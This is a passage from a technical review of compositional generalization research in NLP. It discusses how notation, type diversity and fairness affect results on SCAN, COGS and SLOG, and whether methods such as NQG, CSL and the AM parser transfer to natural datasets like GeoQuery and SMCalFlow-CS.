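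The numbering also affects the hardest case in COGS, subjects with a prepositional phrase ("The cake on the table burned"). In the training data, such phrases appear only in objects, which come late in the sentence, so models never learn to connect them with low variable numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of the sentence and inserted the filler "um" in places, which varied the numbers without adding new meanings. A Transformer's accuracy on this case rose from 0% to 20.5%. In a separate experiment, they added participial phrases, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", to both subjects and objects, and the Transformer reached 24.7% and an LSTM 54.9%.

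Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, includes the joined examples, the fronted objects and the fillers. It also numbers the variables at random and accepts any consistent renaming of them. Models did worse than on a version that kept the original numbers, because they had been using the link between numbers and word positions. The COGS notation had therefore hidden some weaknesses, as well as exaggerating others. On subjects with prepositional phrases, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%.

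A change of notation is a fair comparison only if the meanings stay the same. Other researchers had reported much higher scores with a version of COGS that has no variables. It writes "A zebra needs to walk" as

`need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`

As Wu and colleagues point out, this would also be true if one zebra needed a different zebra to walk, so the new notation had removed part of the task. A reviewer of their paper worried that researchers might keep reformatting the data just to raise scores by a few points. Wu and colleagues agree that this is a risk, but argue that if two notations are truly equivalent, it is worth knowing which one models handle better.

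### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues doubted that variable numbers explained the gain from participial phrases. If the numbers did explain it, adding these phrases to subjects alone should help just as much, because the low numbers occur in subjects. In their replication, a Transformer averaged 32.0% on subjects with prepositional phrases when the training data had participial phrases in both subjects and objects, but 0.2% when only subjects had them.

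Their own explanation is type diversity, the number of different ways to build a category. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one way of building a noun phrase, and "a cat on a mat" counts as another. Adding nouns therefore doesn't change the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding relative clauses increases it. A model trained on several kinds of noun phrase as both subjects and objects is more likely to treat noun phrases as one category whose members are interchangeable. It can then use "a cat on a mat" as a subject even if that phrase appeared only as an object in training. On this account, Patel and colleagues' new verbs helped with "jump" by increasing the type diversity of verbs.

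To test this, Moisio and colleagues added one kind of variety after another to the COGS training data, which never included a subject with a prepositional phrase. The table shows a Transformer's accuracy on such subjects, as the mean and standard deviation over 12 training runs. The training data for each row also includes the additions from the rows above it.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
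| Simple noun phrases, and prepositional phrases in objects | 1.7 ± 1.7 |
| + participial phrases in subjects | 6.2 ± 4.3 |
| + participial phrases in objects | 16.8 ± 8.5 |
| + adjectives | 26.0 ± 13.7 |
| + relative clauses | 55.4 ± 18.2 |
| + plural nouns | 69.3 ± 12.7 |
| + seven more verb tenses | 73.3 ± 10.2 |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 ± 1.9 |

These additions lengthen the training data by about 60%, so the improvement might have come from the extra data alone. As a control, the researchers enlarged the original set by the same amount by putting new words into old sentences, for example turning "Mary saw a cat on a mat" into "Emma painted a cup on a table". Accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%. (The first row of the table is for this enlarged set.) The verb tenses are another check. They add variety but no new noun phrases, so they should have little effect if type diversity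 explains the improvement. Their gain of four points is well within the variation between runs.

The last row is harder to interpret. The artificial phrases contain nonce words, as in "the dog a2 a deck", and their logical forms link two nouns through a relation:

`PrepArtif2.a2(v1, v2)`

The logical form of a prepositional phrase has the same shape, with a different label:

`Nmod.in(v1, v2)`

The jump from 73% to 92% may therefore come as much from the similarity between these phrases and the tested one as from the number of kinds of phrase. The natural additions are better evidence that the number matters, since adjectives and plurals look nothing like "on a mat". But each row of the table includes the additions from the rows before it, so the table doesn't show how much a single addition, such as relative clauses, would help on its own.

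SCAN gave Moisio and colleagues finer control. They generated 120 variants of the training data and trained 14 models on each. The variants differ in the number of added items in three categories:

- The lexical category is verbs, with "jump" held out and up to 90 invented verbs added.
- The next category up is verb phrases. Here "opposite" is held out apart from one short example, and the additions are invented words for other arrangements of a verb and a direction. "Walk avaa left", for instance, means turn left, walk, then turn left twice.
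- The highest category replaces "twice" and "thrice" with patterns that reorder or repeat three verb phrases. One pattern is held out, and the variants add up to 16 others.

In all three categories, accuracy on the held-out item rose from about 0–3% with little type diversity to between 60% and 90% with a lot. The two structural categories were no harder than the lexical one. Accuracy also rose with compound divergence, the difference between the combinations in training and test, whereas on CFQ higher divergence had been associated with lower accuracy.

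The SCAN variants are a less convincing test of structural generalization than the COGS experiment. Each invented structure has its own marker word, such as "avaa", so a model could learn it much as it would learn a new word. More diversity can also lower accuracy when the amount of data stays the same. Increasing the variety of verb phrases raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% with ten added verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% with 90. Moisio and colleagues attribute the drop to having fewer examples of each item, which is consistent with the failures Patel and colleagues found when most verbs had a single example.

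The gains were smaller on SLOG, the larger set of structural tests. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of more varied noun phrases. This average covers 13 of SLOG's 17 cases, so it isn't comparable with the overall scores that others report. Accuracy on shallow center embedding, in which one relative clause sits inside another, rose from near zero to about 80%. It reached about 35% on subjects with a prepositional phrase, but only 1.8% on subjects with a relative clause.

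Notation also affected results on SLOG. For "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the logical form should have a question mark in place of the recipient. If the logical form lists its terms in sentence order, the model has to fill in what the boy returned before it has written the term for "jacket". In training, a question mark was always correct at such a point, and models wrote more than one question mark in 63.2% of their answers to questions of this kind. When the term for "jacket" came first, they did so in 18.1%. Type diversity is therefore one of several causes of the failures.

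In many of these experiments, the same model trained on the same data gave very different results depending on the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights, among other things. With relative clauses added to COGS, for instance, the mean was 55% and the standard deviation was 18 points. A comparison based on one run per dataset could easily rank the datasets in the wrong order. The variation was small where the models nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded. In between, the training data seem to support both the intended rule and a narrower one, and which one a network learns depends on chance.

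### Whether the tests are fair

If the training data fit two rules equally well, it may be unreasonable to expect a model to choose the one the researchers intended. Before COGS existed, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) proposed a formal standard of fairness in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They describe a simple learner that is given the tree structure of every example and the correct value at each point in the tree, and memorises what each function returns for each input. A training set is fair if this learner would get every test example right. One way to guarantee this is to include every function with every input it can receive in the training data.

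A fair test can still contain new sentences. Take sentences that combine "true" and "false" using "implies" and an optional "not" after it. There are eight of these, and four are enough for training:

- true implies false
- true implies not false
- false implies not true
- false implies true

"Implies" occurs here with all four pairs of truth values, and "not" occurs with both truth values. The learner can therefore evaluate "true implies not true", which is not on the list, by first reducing "not true" to "false". A fair task can still be hard. When Geiger and colleagues built fair datasets of logical inferences, standard networks failed to generalize as required, and only models designed for the task did well.

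COGS does not meet this standard. In training, the rule that joins a subject to a verb phrase never receives a subject like "the cake on the table", whose logical form has a different structure from that of "the cake". Wu and colleagues had similar doubts because many languages treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner that finds prepositional phrases only in objects might reasonably infer that they belong only there.

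Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, make the case more strongly. Their example is the adjective "asleep". English allows both "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat", but only "the cat is asleep", so a learner is right to avoid "the asleep cat". They call the test of subjects with prepositional phrases ill-posed, and compare it with an easy COGS test in which the name "Paula" appears in training only on its own.

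Models pass the "Paula" test, they argue, because its logical form looks like that of other names, which appear in every position. Accuracy on "Paula" as a subject fell from 92% to 3% when they gave "Paula" a logical form like a verb's, and to 22% when they instead removed all names from subject position in training. On the hard test, subjects with prepositional phrases, accuracy rose from 4% to 87% after they added subjects with "beside" phrases, but none with "in" or "on", to the training data. T5, a pretrained model, reached 76% without this addition, presumably because the ordinary text it was pretrained on contained many such subjects.

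Moisio and colleagues reply that these experiments show only that the particular structural test was harder than the particular lexical one. Adding the "beside" phrases turns the structural test into a lexical one, since the model then only has to treat "in" and "on" as it treats "beside". They also find Geiger and colleagues unclear about their standard. Geiger and colleagues formally define a property "sufficient for fairness", but then write of a "minimal requirement". Moisio and colleagues accept that complete exposure is sufficient for a fair test but deny that it is necessary.

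Their COGS results support them on this point. The varied training data still contained no subject with a prepositional phrase, so exposure was incomplete, yet Transformers averaged 73% before the artificial phrases were added. But this doesn't make the original test a good one. Jabbar and colleagues' more modest claim, that a test needs enough evidence for the intended rule, fits the same results. The original COGS data provide too little evidence, and other kinds of noun phrase can supply more without including the tested structure.

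The two sides also disagree about what people can do. Moisio and colleagues give an example sentence whose subject begins "The fact that the hedgehog ate almost the whole cake" and later includes a clause about a burrow the hedgehog dug last summer. Readers understand this subject even though they have probably never seen one with exactly the same structure. Moisio and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to expect structural generalization from models too. However, the COGS training data contains no complex subjects, whereas readers of English have seen many.

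Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, tried to test people under the same conditions as a model. They taught English-speaking adults a language with eight invented words and a different word order from English. In the 20 training examples, its one adjective, meaning "blue", modified only grammatical objects. Participants then had to describe scenes with a blue subject. Of the 68 participants, 26 had learned the training examples perfectly. These 26 correctly attached the adjective to the subject in 88% of their answers.

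The participants might have been copying English, so a second experiment gave the adjective the meaning "cracked as a result of the collision". English can express such a result for an object ("wiped the table clean") but not in the same way for a subject. The figure was now 68% among the 55 of 112 participants who learned successfully. Kim and Smolensky do not consider ambiguous training data a flaw in this kind of test, because its purpose is to find out which rule a learner prefers when both are possible.

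Jabbar and colleagues answer that adults come to the experiment "highly pretrained": they already know a language and pick up patterns quickly. They also doubt that the second experiment rules out the influence of English, since a participant could have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. These are good objections to using the human results as a standard for an untrained network. But the experiments do show that the intended rule comes naturally to many adults, so it is reasonable to want the same from a model that has learned a language. A fair comparison would need a model with similar experience, which is why Jabbar and colleagues recommend pretrained models.

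### From a changed grammar to real text

In the experiments with "jump" and with prepositional phrases in subjects, changing only the training data turned models' failures into successes. This shows that the architecture did not make these tasks impossible, and it undermines the claim that Transformers are inherently unable to generalize in these ways. But the original failures could still indicate how models would perform on natural language, if ordinary text gave them as little support for the right rule as SCAN and COGS do.

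Moisio and colleagues think natural language is far more varied than their artificial data. Their most varied COGS data have five natural ways of building a noun phrase, and English also has possessives, compounds like "fire engine", and many others. They find it plausible that the gap between lexical and structural generalization is insignificant for Transformers trained on real data. This is an extrapolation, since none of their models learned from ordinary text. They also don't claim that enough diversity would bring Transformers to a human level.

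Another reason for caution is that ordinary text, though more varied than any of these datasets, is also much more uneven, with a long tail of rare words and constructions. Patel and colleagues' models failed on data that was uneven in roughly this way, though on a far smaller scale. Whether common English constructions give a model enough support to handle rare ones depends on how often each occurs and how much text the model was trained on, and no variant of SCAN or COGS can settle that.

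## Testing SCAN-solving methods on natural data

Changing an artificial grammar can show why a model fails on it, but not whether a fix found there works elsewhere. To test that, researchers take a method that improves results on SCAN, train it on text that people wrote, and check whether it improves results there too.

### A Transformer adjusted for SCAN

Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) ran the most direct test of this kind in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?* Convolutional networks, which combine each word only with its near neighbours, had earlier reached 69.2% on SCAN's "jump" split, while their plain Transformer got 3.4%. They therefore gave the Transformer two features that imitate parts of a convolutional network.

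A Transformer updates its representation of each word by mixing in information from other words, an operation called self-attention. For the words at positions i and j, it computes a score:

αᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + b(i − j)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network derives from the two words. The higher the score, the more information flows from word j to word i. The last term, b, is the relative-position bias, which the standard Transformer lacks. It depends only on how far apart the words are and in which direction. The network learns its values in training, and all distances beyond a limit of two, four or six words share one value per direction. The network can therefore learn to give more weight to the preceding word, for example, whatever that word is. The pretrained model T5 has almost the same feature.

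The other addition is a gate that lets each layer reduce the influence of the surrounding words. A Transformer layer normally adds the result of self-attention to the word's existing representation. Chaabouni and colleagues first multiply that result by 1/(1 + e^(−β)), a number between 0 and 1, where β is a single value learned for each layer.

They also tried the gate alone and two cruder ways of keeping attention local. The table gives percent accuracy on SCAN and BLEU scores for German-to-English translation.

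| Model | "jump" | "around right" | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 3.4 | 97.6 | 34.64 |
| Gate only | 17.2 | 85.2 | 34.28 |
| Gate, with convolutions replacing self-attention | 25.7 | 38.4 | 33.44 |
| Gate, with no attention beyond a fixed distance | 33.6 | 97.6 | 34.32 |
| Gate and relative-position bias | 43.0 | 92.6 | 34.66 |

One variant improved twelvefold on SCAN's "jump" test but gained only 0.02 BLEU in translation, which is well within chance variation. The other three also did much better on "jump" but slightly worse at translation. So the gains on SCAN did not carry over to translation for a language pair with plenty of training data.

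The SCAN scores need some caution because each is an average over three training runs with whichever settings did best on the test set, so it shows what the network can reach under favourable conditions. The standard error on the 43.0% is 9.5 points. The plain Transformer's 97.6% on "around right" also depends on the set-up. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports 19.9% for its plain Transformer, though the two studies' scores on "jump" are almost identical.

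Chaabouni and colleagues used only the variant with the gate and the bias in their main experiments, because it was the only one that did not reduce performance on German–English. It was also the best on "jump", so choosing by SCAN alone would have led to the same model. But their appendix results for the rejected variants show that a gain on SCAN does not guarantee a gain on natural data. The fixed-distance variant was ten times as accurate as the plain Transformer on "jump", yet it did worse in all four directions of the next test.

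That test was translation between English and two languages with little training data, Nepali and Sinhala.

| Direction | Plain (BLEU) | Gate and bias (BLEU) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali to English | 7.94 | 8.40 | 5.8% |
| Sinhala to English | 7.15 | 7.41 | 3.6% |
| English to Nepali | 4.43 | 5.01 | 13.1% |
| English to Sinhala | 2.32 | 2.54 | 9.5% |

The relative gains look substantial because the scores are low. The largest absolute gain is 0.58 BLEU, and translations that score 5 are barely usable with or without it. The experiment also doesn't test composition, since no combinations were withheld from the training data. Chaabouni and colleagues expected composition to matter more when data are scarce, which is plausible, but a bias toward nearby words might help a network with little data for other reasons.

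### Withheld pairs of adjectives and nouns

For a closer parallel to SCAN, Chaabouni and colleagues built a test from French word order. Some French adjectives come before the noun, as in "nouvelle réponse" (new response), and others come after it, as in "réponse spécifique" (specific response). The adjective largely determines the order, so a translator who knows where "new" goes with other nouns can put "new response" in the right order without having seen that phrase. The nouns correspond to "jump" in SCAN, and the adjectives to "twice" and "around left".

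The sentences come from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in several languages. Chaabouni and colleagues chose eight nouns and used a parser to find the adjectives that modify them. They then filtered the training data so that each noun occurred with only one adjective:

| Noun | Only adjective in training | Place of the adjective in French |
|---|---|---|
| solution | permanent | after the noun |
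| response | specific | after the noun |
| organisation | effective | after the noun |
| institution | particular | after the noun |
| decision | good | before the noun |
| source | new | before the noun |
| population | first | before the noun |
| responsibility | big | before the noun |

Sentences without any of these nouns stayed in, leaving about 1.48 million sentence pairs for training. The test uses 659 of the removed sentences. Each combines a noun from the upper half of the table with an adjective from the lower half, or the reverse, as in "good solution" or "particular decision". The French adjective always goes on the opposite side of the noun from where it was in the training data.

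BLEU is too coarse to show whether two particular words in a sentence are translated as expected, and it rose only from 40.86 to 41.43. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore defined a measure, COMP, as the share of translations that contain both the expected noun and the expected adjective. The plain Transformer scored 0.64 and the modified one 0.73, a relative gain of 14%, or about 60 more sentences out of 659.

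Although this is a test of word order, COMP does not check the order of the words, because whenever a model produced both expected words, it also put them in the right order. The models' typical errors were to leave the adjective out or to replace it with a synonym that fits the order seen in training. For example, the plain Transformer translated "a good solution" as "une solution adéquate" instead of "une bonne solution". That is a decent translation, but it suggests that the network had learned to put adjectives after "solution".

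The measure also penalizes some correct answers. The modified model translated "particular decision" as "décision précise", while the reference has "décision particulière". COMP counts this as a failure, even though the word order is right and new for this noun. Adjectives can be translated in many ways, so even a model that had seen every pair in training would score below 1. Without that model's score, it is hard to know how much of the remaining 27% is due to failures of composition.

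Even so, this is the best evidence that an improvement found on SCAN can help with new combinations in real text, although the size of the effect did not transfer. The plain Transformer failed almost completely on "jump" but got nearly two thirds of the French pairs right, probably because each adjective appears with many other nouns in Europarl, while SCAN has only three other verbs. Results on SCAN also did not predict which changes would help most. The gate alone was the least effective variant on "jump" but came second on COMP, with 0.70. All four variants beat the plain Transformer on COMP, but only the full variant's gain was statistically significant. The evidence also comes from only eight nouns and one pair of languages.

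### Architectures designed for SCAN

More specialised networks have done worse. Shaw and colleagues trained two of them, Syntactic Attention and CGPS, on GeoQuery, the small set of human-written questions about US geography. Both networks separate what a word means from how it combines with others, and they come close to solving SCAN's "jump" split, scoring 91.0% and 98.8% respectively. On GeoQuery's ordinary split, which has no special compositional demands, they scored 77.5% and 62.1%. A plain LSTM scored 75.2% in experiments by Li, Jiang and colleagues, whose data and preprocessing differ somewhat. If that is a fair baseline, Syntactic Attention gained only about 2 points on ordinary questions and CGPS lost 13.

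T5, which has no special design for composition, scored 92.9%. Its pretraining gives it an advantage in this comparison, but anyone choosing a method still has to compare them. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained models rival the SCAN-inspired architectures even on the SCAN splits that hold out a single verb.

### Learning a grammar from the data

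SCAN comes from a grammar, so a program that recovers the grammar solves it completely. Shaw and colleagues wrote such a program, NQG, and designed it to work on human-written questions too. It searches for a small quasi-synchronous grammar that can produce every training example. This kind of grammar consists of paired rules like those shown earlier for SCAN.

The search starts with the largest possible grammar, in which each training example is a rule of its own. For GeoQuery and Spider, NQG also adds a rule for every string that occurs in both a question and its query, such as "state" and `state`. It then looks for ways to split long rules into shorter, reusable ones. The rule that pairs "largest state" with `largest ( state )`, for instance, splits into a rule for "state" and this one, where NT marks a slot that any other rule can fill:

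"largest NT₁" → `largest ( NT₁ )`

To decide which splits are worthwhile, NQG computes the length of a code that describes the grammar and then the outputs:

L = l_N · C_N + l_T · C_T − Σ log₂ ( |Z(x, y)| / |Z(x)| )

C_N and C_T count the slots and the ordinary symbols in all the rules, and l_N and l_T are their weights (1 and 8 for GeoQuery). The sum runs over the training examples. Z(x) is the set of all derivations of question x, whatever query they produce, and Z(x, y) is the set of those that produce the correct query y. If half the derivations of a question produce the wrong query, that question adds one bit. The formula penalizes both large grammars and grammars that allow wrong queries.

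Suppose the grammar has separate rules for "largest state", "largest city" and "largest lake". Each contains six ordinary symbols, two in the phrase and four in the query. An ordinary symbol adds 8 to the grammar's size and a slot adds 1, so the three rules have a total size of 3 × 6 × 8 = 144. The general rule has four ordinary symbols and two slots, for a size of 34. If the grammar already has rules for "state", "city" and "lake", NQG can replace the three specific rules with the general one and reduce the grammar's size by 110. At every step it makes the change that reduces the size most, provided the grammar can still derive all the training examples. It stops when no change would make the grammar smaller.

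The resulting rules can combine in ways that never occurred in training. Four of the rules NQG learned from GeoQuery are:

- "how many NT₁ pass through NT₂" → `answer(count(intersection(NT₁, loc_1(NT₂))))`
- "rivers" → `river`
- "the largest NT₁" → `largest(NT₁)`
- "state" → `state`

These grammar rules are enough to translate "how many rivers pass through the largest state" into a query. When several derivations are possible, NQG scores them with a neural network built on BERT, a pretrained model that represents words in context, and outputs the query from the highest-scoring one.

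NQG gives no answer when no derivation exists, so Shaw and colleagues combined it with T5 in a hybrid, NQG-T5, which uses T5's answer in those cases. In the table below, coverage is the percentage of test questions the grammar answers, and precision is the percentage of those answers that are correct. The other columns give accuracy. MCD and TMCD splits make the combinations in training and test as different as possible, and the template split withholds whole query patterns from training.

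| Test | T5 | Grammar alone | Hybrid | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 62.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAN, length | 14.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAN, MCD | 15.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, ordinary | 92.9 | 76.8 | 92.9 | 80.2 | 95.7 |
| GeoQuery, template | 87.0 | 61.9 | 88.8 | 64.5 | 95.8 |
| GeoQuery, length | 39.1 | 37.4 | 52.2 | 43.3 | 86.4 |
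| GeoQuery, TMCD | 54.3 | 41.1 | 56.6 | 43.7 | 94.1 |
| Spider, random | 82.0 | 1.3 | 81.8 | 1.5 | 87.5 |
| Spider, TMCD | 60.9 | 0.5 | 60.8 | 0.6 | 85.7 |

The grammar raises accuracy by 85 points or so on two of the SCAN splits, by 2 to 13 points on the compositional splits of GeoQuery, and not at all on Spider. The way the hybrid works explains most of this pattern:

gain = coverage × (grammar's precision − T5's accuracy on the same questions)

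On GeoQuery's TMCD split, the grammar covered 43.7% of the questions and added 2.3 points, which implies that T5 alone already answered about 89% of the covered questions correctly. The same calculation gives T5 only about 56% on the length split, where the grammar had much more room to improve on it.

On the length splits of both SCAN and the natural datasets, T5 rarely wrote outputs much longer than the longest in its training data. T5 also had trouble with symbols it had seen only once in training, as earlier networks did with "jump". On the TMCD split of GeoQuery, 53% of its wrong answers were for queries containing a symbol that occurs in only one training example. Two weaknesses that SCAN exposes therefore also appear with human-written questions, although the remedy that works perfectly on SCAN helps much less on those questions.

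### Why the grammar misses so many questions

The sizes of the grammars show how much regularity NQG found. It reduced 16,727 SCAN examples to 21 rules and 600 GeoQuery questions to 234 rules. It produced 4,155 rules for 3,282 Spider questions, more than one per question.

NQG can only use a rule if the question contains exactly the words in the rule. One of its Spider rules begins "what is the id of the NT₁ named NT₂ ?", and it does not apply to a question that starts "give me the id of" or has "called" in place of "named". These wordings mean the same thing, but the grammar cannot represent that two phrases are similar. It would need a separate rule for each wording, and it can only learn wordings that occur in training. This problem does not arise in SCAN because each meaning has very few wordings, all built from the same thirteen words.

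NQG also treats the queries `intersection(a, b)` and `intersection(b, a)` as unrelated strings, even though they return the same result, so it may miss a pattern that two examples share. Shaw and colleagues limited each rule to two slots and used a simple search that can produce a poor grammar.

Spider is harder still because its queries are in SQL. A phrase in a GeoQuery question usually corresponds to one continuous piece of the query. In SQL, a single phrase may affect several separate clauses, and a synchronous rule can't easily keep them consistent. Most of the Spider rules therefore just replace the name of a table or column with a slot and leave the rest of the question unchanged. Some of the failure on Spider is thus due to the output language rather than the variety of English.

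### Using the grammar to write training data

A grammar that can't parse most questions may still generate useful training data for a model that can. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation* to develop CSL, a successor to NQG. CSL learns a grammar in much the same way as NQG, but with a faster search and up to four slots per rule. It then assigns each rule a probability that depends on the slot it fills and the rule that slot belongs to, so that it can generate new questions together with their queries. Qiu and colleagues sampled 100,000 such pairs for each dataset and trained T5 on a roughly equal mix of these and the original examples.

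They tested the method on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and SMCalFlow-CS, a set of requests to a digital assistant. In SMCalFlow-CS, nearly all the training requests are about either calendar events or a company's staff directory, and the hard test requests involve both, as in "create an event with my manager". The training set includes only 8, 16 or 32 of these mixed requests. The table compares T5 alone, T5 with CSL's grammar in a hybrid like NQG-T5, and T5 trained on the sampled data.

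| Test | Coverage | T5 | Hybrid | T5 with sampled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 100 | 14.4 | 100 | 99.2 |
| COGS | 99.9 | 89.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| GeoQuery, template | 61.0 | 84.8 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 44.3 | 69.2 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 29.0 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 67.8 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 8 mixed examples | 6.6 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 51.6 |
| SMCalFlow-CS, 32 mixed examples | 13.0 | 59.0 | 60.6 | 70.4 |

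Training on data sampled from the grammar is clearly better than the hybrid on the human-written datasets, though the two differ little on the artificial ones. With eight mixed examples, the grammar covers only one in fifteen of the mixed requests in SMCalFlow-CS, yet training on the sampled data raises accuracy by 17 points. Most of that improvement is on requests that the grammar can't parse, where T5's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 50.1%. T5 had evidently learned something about how the parts combine and applied it to wordings that the grammar doesn't cover.

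This is stronger evidence of transfer than the results for NQG-T5. The same procedure nearly solves SCAN and brings large gains on two natural datasets, though these gains are uneven and smaller than on SCAN. Accuracy fell by about one point on SMCalFlow-CS requests that concern only one topic. The procedure also needed some manual preparation, including a few hand-written starting rules for SMCalFlow-CS and a version of COGS without variables, a kind of notation that Wu and colleagues criticized for removing part of the task. Qiu and colleagues did not test CSL on Spider, where NQG had failed.

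They also reran NQG-T5 on new splits of GeoQuery, averaging over three template splits and three TMCD splits. The gain on the length split was again large, at 12 points or more, and the gain on the TMCD split was again about 2 points. But the small gain on the template split disappeared, with 84.2% for the hybrid and 84.8% for T5 alone. This isn't an independent replication, because three of the four researchers behind NQG took part, but it does suggest that differences of one or two points on a test set of a few hundred questions mean little.

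Other methods create training data without learning a grammar, and their gains can depend heavily on the model trained on it. One of them, GECA, swaps fragments of training examples that occur in similar surroundings. *Learning to Substitute Spans towards Improving Compositional Generalization* (Li, Wei and Lian, 2023) reports that GECA raised an LSTM's accuracy on "jump" from 1.3% to 95.2%. On a template split of GeoQuery, it added 2 points for the LSTM and 11 for BART, a pretrained model similar to T5. On COGS, it lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 7 points. Qiu and colleagues found that it lowered T5's accuracy by 2 points on their own template splits, because some of the examples it produces are wrong.

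Li, Wei and Lian's own method, SpanSub, swaps longer stretches of text. It can replace "largest" with "largest city in the smallest" to produce "What is the population of the largest city in the smallest state?" They compared it with LexSym, which swaps only single words, and used an LSTM with both methods.

| Test | LSTM | With LexSym | With SpanSub |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, lexical cases | 69.3 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
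| COGS, subjects with prepositional phrases | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.8 |
| GeoQuery, template | 58.6 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| GeoQuery, ordinary | 75.2 | 81.6 | 82.4 |

Both methods helped a great deal with human-written questions. Their results on GeoQuery are close, although on the structural case in COGS one method fails completely and the other nearly succeeds. Swapping single words seems to be enough for most of GeoQuery's template split. A method could therefore improve structural generalization but barely raise scores on a natural test that rarely requires it.

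SpanSub is also hard to transfer in practice because it requires information about which part of each input corresponds to which part of the output, and which words are interchangeable. The notation in COGS more or less provides this information. Li, Wei and Lian acknowledge that there is no general procedure for obtaining it, so anyone with a new dataset has to find a suitable procedure.

### From natural text to COGS

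*Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser* (Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller, 2022) takes the opposite approach and tests a system for natural text, the AM parser, on artificial data. Earlier work had shown that the parser performs well on all the major collections of ordinary sentences annotated with graphs of their meanings.

The AM parser is designed to build a sentence's meaning, represented as a graph, from parts. For "The boy wants to sleep soundly", a neural network chooses a small piece of graph for each word that contributes to the meaning. The piece for "want" has open slots for who wants something and what they want. A second network predicts a tree that links the words, with each link standing for one of two operations. "Apply" fills a slot, so that "boy" becomes the one who wants. "Modify" attaches something optional, as "soundly" attaches to "sleep".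 Fixed rules then assemble the graph from these pieces and links.

Weißenhorn and colleagues converted the logical forms in COGS to graphs and trained the parser on the graphs. The table shows the parser's accuracy by type of generalization, alongside that of the best sequence-to-sequence model in their comparison.

| System | Prepositional phrase in subject | Nested prepositional phrases | Nested "that" clauses | Lexical cases (mean) |
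|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM parser with BERT | 59 | 36 | 100 | 82 |
| AM parser with BERT and distance | 72 | 97 | 100 | 76 |
| AM parser with distance only | 26 | 98 | 100 | 61 |
| Best sequence-to-sequence model | 0 | 39 | 12 | 99 |

The parser and the sequence-to-sequence model have opposite strengths. When the parser made lexical errors, it often built the right structure but inserted the wrong word, such as "kennel" for "hedgehog". With 100 training sentences for each such word instead of one, the version with BERT and distance reached 98.4% overall.

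The "distance" in the table is an added input that tells the parser how far apart two words are. Weißenhorn and colleagues introduced it because COGS always attaches a prepositional phrase to the noun just before it. The input raised accuracy on nested prepositional phrases from 36% to 97% by making this convention easier to learn, but real English does not follow the convention. The parser had done well on natural text before the input was added, so those results are for a slightly different version from the one that nearly solves COGS.

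The study shows that a parser with built-in composition can also cope with the variety of ordinary sentences, which NQG could not. (Weißenhorn and colleagues describe NQG's accuracy on both GeoQuery and Spider as very low, which is true of Spider, but on GeoQuery's ordinary split it was 77%.) However, they trained the parser separately for each dataset and did not withhold any combinations from training when they tested it on natural text. Its high scores on both kinds of data therefore don't show that the ability COGS measures makes the parser good at natural text. Weißenhorn and colleagues say it remains unclear how performance on either kind of data transfers to the other.

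*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) goes further with the same parser, concluding that structural generalization needs an architecture aware of sentence structure. Qiu and colleagues' T5 is a counterexample to the claim about architecture, since it scored 99.5% on COGS without such an architecture, although a grammar had produced much of its training data. Moisio and colleagues' Transformers also handled most subjects with prepositional phrases once their training data were varied enough. A direct test of the claim for natural language would compare the AM parser with an unstructured model on human-written sentences whose structures were missing from both models' training data.

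## Whether synthetic and natural benchmarks rank models alike

Chaabouni and colleagues' modified Transformers ranked differently on SCAN's "jump" split and the French adjective test, but those models differed in only one or two features. Sun and colleagues compared rankings much more broadly, using six kinds of model and four datasets, and found that most tests of compositional generalization rank models differently from one another.

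### Construct validity and rank correlation

Their study concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) traces formal checks of construct validity to psychological testing, where traits such as personality can't be observed directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions that go back to Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). For example, two arithmetic tests should rank pupils in much the same order, and neither should agree as closely with a spelling test.

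To measure agreement between benchmarks, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced concurrence, the correlation between the scores that two benchmarks give to the same set of models. Sun and colleagues adopted this measure and used a correlation called Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the models. For n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If both benchmarks prefer the same model in A of these pairs and different models in D of them, then

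τ = (A − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 if two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The benchmarks disagree on a share (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs of models (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, 2026), so a τ of 0.6 means that they disagree on a fifth of the pairs.

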